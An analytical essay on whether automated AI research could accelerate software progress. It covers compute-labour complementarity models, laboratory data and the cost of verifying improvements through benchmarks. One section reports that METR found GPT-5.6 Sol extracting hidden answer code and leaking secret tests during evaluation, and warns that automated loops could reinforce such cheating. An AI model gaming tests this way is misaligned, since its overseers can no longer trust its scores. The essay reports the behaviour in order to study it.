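The claim that hardware stays fixed is false for recent years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre chip, in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. The claim makes sense for a burst of progress too fast for anyone to build more chips in time. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* covers the other case, in which compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate after automation. Software progress then speeds up even if the self-improvement loop cannot sustain itself. The objection is therefore much stronger against self-sustaining acceleration than against faster progress in general, and its strength depends on how strongly thinking and experiments complement each other.

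### How complements create a ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *Y* is effective research effort, *K* is compute for experiments, and *L* is research labour, human or AI. All three are measured relative to their starting values, so they begin at 1. The weight on compute is α (alpha). At the start, 1 per cent more compute raises research effort by α per cent.

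The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is 1, research effort is a weighted sum of the two inputs, and enough labour can replace any amount of compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, *K^α × L^(1−α)*, in which more labour always helps, but by less and less. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and adding labour to a fixed amount of compute can raise research effort only up to a limit.

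If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows, *Y* approaches a ceiling of *α^(1/ρ)*, because a large number raised to a negative power is close to zero and the labour term disappears. The table assumes equal weights and also gives σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
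|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.7 | 0.59 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The four cases are hard to tell apart with ten times the labour, but they differ by a factor of 12 with a thousand times. Small changes in the number of researchers therefore reveal little about what a huge increase would do.

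The ceiling also depends on α, which gets less attention than ρ. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute made up 59 per cent of the total. Setting α to 0.59 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 14 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 3.7 when ρ is −0.4. The pace of progress could rise by even less, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling research effort raises the pace by 52 per cent (a λ of 0.6 in the Jones model), a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress 8 times as fast.

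### Is a factory a good guide?

When Epoch AI made the compute objection, it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used estimates from other parts of the economy. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's main example, a 2014 study in which the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that complements this strong would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

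A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which gives a fivefold ceiling if the weights are equal. Tom Davidson of Forethought rounded ρ to −0.4 and got a ceiling of about sixfold, and he could not tell how Epoch AI had reached its own figure. He had heard that estimates of ρ across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about twofold to 100-fold.

Davidson thinks these numbers are weak evidence about AI research. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two. Full automation could change it by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster-thinking ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its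 best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, though eight guesses are also weak evidence. If they are right, better researchers alone would produce the entire sixfold gain that Davidson's calculation from manufacturing allows for unlimited labour.

Davidson also argues that extra workers become more useful once production has had time to adapt. A factory that suddenly gets ten times as many workers can't use most of them, because its machines and layout suit the old number. Over decades, businesses invent production methods that suit the labour and equipment they have, and Cobb–Douglas describes long-run growth fairly well. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research in days or weeks, so the long-run value of ρ, near 0, might apply almost at once. This is plausible for code and planning, but less so for methods that a laboratory can only validate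 with slow training runs.

He also offers a deliberately unrealistic example in which a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers has them work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. But AI researchers run on chips, and working through a calculation in thought takes far more compute than doing it directly. The example shows that the formula fails for unlimited labour that needs no compute, but this does not help a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

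Davidson also replies that abundant researchers could waste less compute on bugs and badly chosen experiments, run smaller trials and optimise every piece of code. Some of these steps have no counterpart in a washing-machine factory. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a sense of the scope for faster debugging, as it describes a test based on 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He therefore places ρ between −0.2 and 0. He is choosing ρ to fit his intuition about the ceiling on the speed-up, which reverses the usual order of inference, and he acknowledges that a sceptic can simply accept a low ceiling.

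His last reply is that CES treats research as a process limited by its scarcest input. If there are several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small trials or building better software around a finished model, then only one of them needs to be unblocked. This reply works only if that route can lead to large improvements.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He argues that a ρ of −0.2 differs little from 0 until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that the difference matters sooner, since a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort tenfold when ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold when it is 0.

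### The argument from history

The history of deep learning offers another test of strong complementarity. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the labour in leading research by perhaps three or four. Suppose that ρ is −0.4, that the two inputs matter equally today, and that labour has grown by three and a half orders of magnitude. The formula then implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by only about 1 per cent. That is hard to believe, because a few researchers with good ideas transformed the field in that period.

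The same history gives a different result if the scarce input is experiments near frontier scale. Suppose each uses 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run. The compute used in the largest runs has grown at least as fast as laboratories' research compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run has stayed roughly constant or fallen. If effective labour grew tenfold over the same period, a ρ of −0.4 implies that the share of experiments in the formula rose from 28 per cent to 50 per cent. Extra researchers would still help, but experiments would be a tighter constraint than before, which fits researchers' complaints that they want more compute.

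Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, because training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute and the world can now run fewer such experiments than ten years ago. He sees no sign of a slowdown. However, the world's total compute may be the wrong measure. A laboratory whose spending on a model rises from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 trials at a thousandth of full size for an extra half of the model's cost. Growth in the number of researchers could also have hidden a slowdown. Davidson's reply therefore weakens the claim that near-frontier experiments are indispensable, but does not refute it.

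### What four laboratories bought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ using data from AI companies instead of factories. It puts the CES formula inside the Jones model and assumes that AI systems can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. It then derives the conditions under which growth becomes explosive in the strict sense.

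If σ is above 1, an explosion requires *r*, the returns to research, to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Even without an explosion, a large temporary gain is still possible if σ is below 1.

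The method estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from what companies buy as prices change. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, a company should buy far more compute per researcher. For example, a σ of 2.58 means that when researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, the company uses about six times as much compute per researcher. If σ is close to zero, the amount of compute per researcher hardly changes.

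Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database and wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. They used cloud providers' chip rental prices as the price of compute. They assumed that AI contributed no research labour in this period.

They used two definitions of the compute input. The simpler one is the total compute available for research. The other is the number of frontier-scale experiments that this compute could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. They multiply this number by a constant that reflects how much researchers can learn from small runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, the constant is 1,000. Its value does not affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays fixed.

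| Data or method | σ, counting all compute | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The input looks like a strong substitute for labour when it is measured as compute, but like an almost perfect complement when it is measured as experiments. In the latter case, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

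A simplified example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose that the price of compute halves while wages and staff stay constant. The laboratory's largest training run becomes four times as large, and it buys four times as much research compute. If the input is compute, its price halved and the quantity quadrupled, so σ is 2. If the input is frontier experiments, each one needs four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much. The laboratory still runs the same number with the same staff, so σ is 0. In both versions, the laboratory spends more on compute relative to wages, either because compute became cheaper or because experiments became more expensive and it could not do without them.

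Both estimates depend heavily on doubtful inputs. The most doubtful is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. In Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, final training runs took only about a tenth of research and development compute, which suggests that much of the training compute in the press report was actually used for experiments. An error in the ratio would bias the results only if it was not constant.

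The estimate for all compute also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices. They describe the results as similar in every check, but a different price calculation gives a σ of 0.89, which indicates complements. With equal weights, that value would still allow research effort to rise about 325-fold. Better algorithms also lower the estimate, because they get more out of each unit of compute and so make it effectively cheaper than its rental price. If algorithms had also become three times as efficient in the simplified example, σ would be 1.4 instead of 2.

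The margin of error for frontier experiments, which allows for poor data, includes a σ of 0.7, the value for manufacturing. A σ that high would permit a fivefold gain instead of none.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The simple version, which uses all compute, has better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change σ, and doing so moves σ from 2.58 to about 0. This is good evidence that the simple version leaves out something important. It is weaker evidence that the other version is right, since both could be wrong.

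The constant for learning from small runs matters more for the future than for these estimates. If AI researchers learned to get the same information from runs a tenth as large, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. The frontier-experiments version would then allow a tenfold gain even with a σ of 0. Strong complementarity therefore prevents a software-only acceleration only if small runs continue to predict the results of large ones poorly.

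### Modelling research without the CES formula

The CES formula describes how labour and compute combine at one moment. A self-improvement loop unfolds over time, and each discovery can make the same chips and the same researchers more productive. The Jones model can represent this directly. With a fixed stock of chips, one version is

*growth rate of A = c × A^(a × d + λ × m − β)*

As before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, λ is the response of progress to research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new exponent *a* is the response of progress to compute. The exponent *d* measures how much software improvements increase the effective compute for experiments, and *m* measures how much they improve the AI researchers. The constant *c* includes the fixed stock of chips. Growth accelerates if *a × d + λ × m* is greater than β.

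Suppose that *a* and λ are both 0.3 and β is 0.5. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of useful experiments and the output of the AI researchers, *d* and *m* are both 1. The two benefits then add up to 0.6, which is more than β, so growth accelerates. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, better software does not increase the number that can be run, so *d* is 0. The sum drops to 0.3 and growth slows, unless *m* is above 1.67, which would mean that each doubling of efficiency more than triples the AI researchers' output.

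This approach is a more useful way to frame the dispute than a single value of ρ, because it separates how much a better algorithm helps experiments from how much it helps researchers. The second effect is probably the most important unknown, because no other industry's products have done that industry's research.

Without CES, the Jones model puts no limit on how far extra labour can raise research output when compute is fixed, because its equation multiplies the contributions of labour and compute, as Cobb–Douglas does. A modeller who believes there is a limit can put a CES formula inside the model, as Whitfill and Wu did. Even then, strong complementarity need not prevent acceleration. If better software doubles both the number of useful experiments and the effective labour, research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the condition for acceleration is again that *r* exceeds 1.

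### What compute does to the estimated returns

Most estimates of *r* count researchers or published papers, and thereby credit all progress to people. OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 allows a rough estimate that includes compute. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. If compute supplies two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third, the calculation, in natural logarithms, is

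*r = 1.1 ÷ (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) = 0.96*

That is close to the threshold, but it assumes that both labour and computing power grow. With a fixed stock of chips, only labour can grow, and under Cobb–Douglas labour accounts for a third of research effort. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on a third of *r*, or 0.32. The same correction reduces the central estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to 0.47. To sustain acceleration, *r* would have to be above 3.

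Forethought's simulation makes a much smaller adjustment for the loss of growing compute, multiplying *r* by 0.75. Multiplying by one-third instead would give an *r* of 0.75 rather than 1.7, before Forethought's final reduction for approaching limits, and would change the simulation's central case from acceleration to slowdown.

The correction also has weaknesses. The weight of two-thirds comes from OpenAI's spending, which reflects productivity only if the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Laboratories struggle to hire the best researchers, so an extra researcher may be worth much more than their salary. The calculation also ignores ideas from outside the company, including the academic work that OpenAI's models build on. Staff and compute grow more slowly in academia, so including that work would reduce the growth in research effort and raise *r*. Like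 the CES models, the correction treats a more capable AI researcher as a larger number of researchers, but a million copies of GPT-2 could not replace one good scientist.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of the company's researchers that provides another check on the weight. It asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If the two losses are equally bad and research follows Cobb–Douglas, compute has a weight of 0.59, the same as its share of OpenAI's spending in 2024. The agreement may be a coincidence. The survey had 101 respondents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and people may not be good at judging such trades. Still, a weight near 0.6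 would require an *r* above about 2.4, well above most estimates.

### Trials that could settle more of it

More analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle the dispute, because compute, staff and training runs grew together. Researchers could separate their effects by randomly assigning compute budgets to similar teams and comparing how much each team improves an algorithm. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of this kind to measure how far research effort can substitute for compute.

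The trial should also vary labour by a large factor. Suppose one group of teams gets ten times as many AI researchers as another, with the same compute for experiments. The CES formula with equal weights predicts a 3.2-fold gain in research effort if ρ is 0 and a 2.4-fold gain if ρ is −0.4. Differences between teams could easily hide that gap. With a thousand times as many AI researchers, the predicted gains are 32-fold and 4.9-fold. A laboratory could not hire a thousand times as many people for a trial, but it could run a thousand times as many copies of an agent on a small problem. It would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute for experiments, because teams with more agents would also use more chips.

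Experiments on a small problem cannot show whether their results apply at frontier scale. To find out, researchers would have to take improvements found in small runs and test them in steadily larger ones. If most of the improvements keep their value, laboratories can learn from small runs, and the number of frontier experiments matters less. If many fail or change rank, that would support the view that the number of frontier experiments limits progress. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI describes a test in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model on a single chip, and cautions that success does not demonstrate the ability to design or run training at frontier scale.

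A third trial would measure how much of past progress came from better data. Researchers could train old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, in every combination. If data explain most of the gain, progress may depend less on better algorithms than it does in the models, and a software-only acceleration looks less likely. That result would point to data as a possible bottleneck but would not prove that one exists, because AI systems might also produce better data by filtering text or writing new practice problems.

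### Researchers and experiments compete for chips

In the models so far, using AI labour doesn't reduce the number of experiments a laboratory can run. In practice, AI labour and experiments both need chips, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between them.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and uses half to run AI researchers and half to run experiments. The two inputs have equal weight, and research effort starts at 1. Better software then lets each unit run ten times as many AI researchers, while a useful experiment still needs as much compute as before. The laboratory's best response depends on whether the inputs are substitutes (here, ρ = 0.5) or complements (ρ = −0.4).

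| Units for AI researchers | Units for experiments | Research effort if substitutes | Research effort if complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 34 | 66 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

If the inputs are substitutes, the laboratory should move most of its chips to the researchers, who have become the more efficient way to make progress. If they are complements, it should move chips away from the researchers and use them to run more experiments. A laboratory that mistakes complements for substitutes and gives researchers 91 units ends up with less research effort than it had before they improved.

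If research effort and computing power are complements, a laboratory can also move chips to experiments as its AI researchers need less computing power to run. Experiments can eventually use nearly all the chips, twice as many as at the start, which raises the greatest possible gain at a ρ of −0.4 from 5.7-fold to 11.3-fold.

A company can also get research compute from the chips that serve its customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving and research in 2025. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent. If a company uses half its chips for serving and moves the whole saving to research, its research compute rises by 20 per cent. Research effort then adds directly to compute, but the company can free each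 chip only once.

According to OpenAI's July 2026 figure, the share of its research compute that runs coding models rose 100-fold in six months. This could have taken little compute from experiments, because a share that grows 100-fold must start at 1 per cent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, experiments and other research lost only about a tenth of the total. If research compute also doubled over those six months, as OpenAI's overall growth in 2025 would suggest, the amount left for them still rose by about 80 per cent.

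The inference cost per researcher is no longer trivial. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. By October the figure was $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users were using at least $23,000. If a GPU costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $2,400 pays for 960 GPU-hours, enough for about four training runs of a 1-billion-weight model at the cost reported in *LinMix*. Customer prices include a profit margin, so the agents probably displace fewer runs than this.

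Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its researchers had both more agents and more compute by then, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. The company expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

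The division of chips between AI researchers and experiments could eventually provide evidence of whether one can substitute for the other. In the CES model, when AI researchers become cheaper to run relative to experiments, their share of the chips rises if the two are substitutes and falls if they are complements. The recent increase in their share does not distinguish between these cases, because it largely reflects human researchers starting to use agents that had only just become good enough. Median use at OpenAI was still growing by 62 per cent a month in October. Changes in the agents' share would be more informative once nearly every human researcher relies on them and the cost of running them continues to fall.

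## What it costs to know that a change is an improvement

The resources needed to judge an experiment's result are separate from those needed to run it. Testing a change to a pretraining recipe requires a training run, but checking afterwards whether the loss fell takes very little more compute, because every word of a text the model has not seen tests its predictions. A change to how an AI agent plans its work may take very little effort to make, but the researcher then has to set the agent many long tasks to find out whether it helped.

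Loss is so easy to measure that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that all developers report a version of it, called perplexity, as a common measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but objects that it leaves out at least half of what matters. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. To judge that kind of progress, a laboratory has to set tasks for its models and count their successes.

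### How many tests a small gain needs

Suppose an agent solves 50 per cent of a certain kind of task and a changed version solves 51 per cent. With 1,000 tasks, each score typically misses the true value by about 1.6 points, so chance can easily hide the gain. If each version attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks each one needs is roughly

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²*

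Here *p* is the score and *d* is the gain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 39,000 tasks per version, and detecting a five-point gain takes about 1,600, because the number of tasks is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

A paired comparison needs fewer tasks. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so neither gets an easier set by chance, and only the tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose that out of every 1,000 tasks, the new version solves 55 that the old one fails, and the old version solves 45 that the new one fails. Their results then differ on 10 per cent of the tasks, and about 7,800 tasks are enough to detect the one-point gain.

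The table gives the cost of testing both versions, assuming that a short question takes a few seconds and costs a tenth of a cent, and that an agent task takes two hours and costs $10 an hour in inference.

| Gain to detect | Comparison | Tasks per version | Cost with short questions | Cost with two-hour agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Separate samples | 39,000 | $78 | $1.6 million |
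| 1 point | Same tasks, 10% disagreement | 7,800 | $16 | $310,000 |
| 5 points | Separate samples | 1,600 | $3 | $63,000 |
| 5 points | Same tasks, 10% disagreement | 310 | 60 cents | $12,000 |

Judging costs almost nothing for short questions, but for agent tasks it can cost far more than the experiment. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $1.6 million would pay for about 2,700 of the 1-billion-weight training runs in *LinMix*.

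Comparing two versions of a model on the same tasks reduces the number of attempts needed to detect an improvement, but chance differences between attempts limit the reduction. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has an even chance of solving each mixed task, its result would change from one attempt to the next on a sixth of all tasks. Detecting a one-point gain would then take about 13,000 attempts by each version. Which tasks are hard also varies between models, and METR (2026) noted in January that comparing models on the same tasks makes its error bars only "a bit smaller".

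Automated research adds to the cost because it produces more candidates to test. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes, of which 20 give a one-point gain and 980 do nothing. Tests of the size above would detect 16 of the 20, but about 25 useless changes would also appear to help by chance, so most of the accepted changes would be worthless. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would solve this, but each candidate would need 2.2 times as many tests. Even at the 5 per cent rate, paired tests of all 1,000 candidates on two-hour tasks would cost about $160 million. A laboratory would therefore use cheaper tests first to discard most candidates, which works only if those tests rank the candidates in roughly the right order.

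### When the tasks run out

When a benchmark becomes too easy for the best models, scores on its replacement are hard to compare with the old ones. METR designed the time horizon to avoid this problem by placing all models on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed human experts on each task and then looked at how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. They fitted a curve of the form

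*p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model solves 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

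To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) noted in March that none took more than 30 hours. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The journalist Timothy B. Lee shows how uncertain the estimates had become in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

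Longer tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks with three attempts each would cost $720,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks.

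METR has since extended the suite. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends with a warning that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimating how long a task takes people costs much less than measuring it, but adds another source of error.

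Time horizons are better at showing a trend than at ranking two similar models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would be wrong if METR had hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

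Equal multiples of a time horizon do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A time horizon is also too imprecise for a laboratory choosing between two versions of an agent, and METR itself sees little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

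### Wrong answers and false successes

Errors in a test matter most when models are close to the top score. About 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, contain errors, and Lee notes that no model can score much above 93 per cent without cheating. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent. If it got all the faulty questions wrong, they made up about two-thirds of its failures. Fixing a tenth of the rest would then raise its score by only about a third of a point. A model that had memorised the faulty answers would gain up to 6.5 points without any improvement in its general knowledge.

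Agent tasks have more parts that can go wrong, including the instructions, the software environment and the program that scores the result. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious runs.

Much of that review concerns cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted early attempts with hidden code that revealed the secret tests. The model's estimated time horizon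 depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

| How METR counts a cheating run | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, that difference equals a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating runs as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was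 not far ahead of its rivals.

Cheating does more damage in a self-improvement loop than in a single evaluation. A laboratory that automatically keeps every change that raises the score will also keep changes that make agents better at finding hidden answers, and those agents then work on the next round of changes. The laboratory can fix each weakness it finds in the evaluation, but more capable agents may find ones its staff missed.

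### Abilities that are cheap to check

Improvements are easier to verify in some kinds of work than in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Much of the narrow work is easy to check, since a program can time code or measure loss. Managing a company or choosing a long-term research direction is much harder to score. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow capabilities, so it could accelerate while the broad ones lag.

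A laboratory's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its models' broad capabilities grow more and more slowly. Suppose each tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency itself grow 1.58 times as fast, so the loop is self-sustaining. If the same tenfold rise also halves the percentage gain in broad capabilities from each further 1 per cent of efficiency, because data for those abilities are scarce, then broad capabilities grow only 0.79 times as fast as before (1.58 × 0.5).

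Cunningham and colleagues call this division a strong simplification. Mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration would still affect the economy. A narrow system might also discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every domain. They still think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a general one in the near term.

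Existing measurements show that AI performance varies widely by kind of work. METR found time horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on those tasks. Agents also did substantially worse in METR's tests when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap between benchmark scores and real research partly to mechanical scoring, which biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks.

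Research requires skill both at tasks with quick feedback and at tasks with slow feedback. A laboratory can check within hours whether a kernel runs faster, but may need a year to learn whether a new line of research was worth starting. If AI systems improve mainly at tasks with quick feedback, people will still have to do the others, and their time will limit the pace of recursive self-improvement.

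### Would data for hard-to-check work slow the loop?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman in every field. Nobody becomes good at most tasks without practice, he reasons, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice. The internet contains a lot of code, which is what programmers produce, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. An algorithm that needs only a thousandth as much data doesn't help if no relevant data exist.

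Reed expects simulations to fail for two reasons. First, AI systems isolated in a data centre could not tell whether they were improving at a task they had never seen done. Second, some information does not exist until people act, such as whether customers will buy a new product. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He predicts that an isolated AI would improve its benchmark scores but only appear to approach superintelligence.

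In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed extends the argument to AI research, which also depends on unwritten skills such as running huge computing clusters and judging which experiments are worth doing. He suspects that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI companies would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He thinks such delays could add several years.

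Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. The cost of measuring well-defined work supports his view. At Lee's price of $8,000 per attempt, having a person attempt each of 1,600 month-long tasks once would cost about $13 million. If a laboratory can specify a task and hire people to do it, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

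Money helps less when experts are scarce or results take a long time. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions. He told Transformer that the work needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of the best ones is limited. A laboratory that pays for 1,000 one-year research projects at once will still wait a year for the results.

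Davidson's full reply, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), relies less on money. He argues that better software saves data as well as compute, so the loop does not need an ever-growing supply of data. He also distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method behind AlphaZero can master both games. If automated researchers discover a method that learns as efficiently as people, it should work on tasks those researchers never saw. Recording 1,000 people in each job for four months would then provide more than 300 years of experience per job.

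Davidson does expect data to slow the loop in two ways. Developers can now improve their data by collecting the best human work, but AI systems that surpass human experts will have to create better examples themselves. Today's models also learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials and programs, which won't exist for new methods. Davidson would be surprised if these effects more than doubled the length of a software-driven acceleration. But he thinks data might significantly delay the full automation of AI research in the first place, which is a large concession to Reed.

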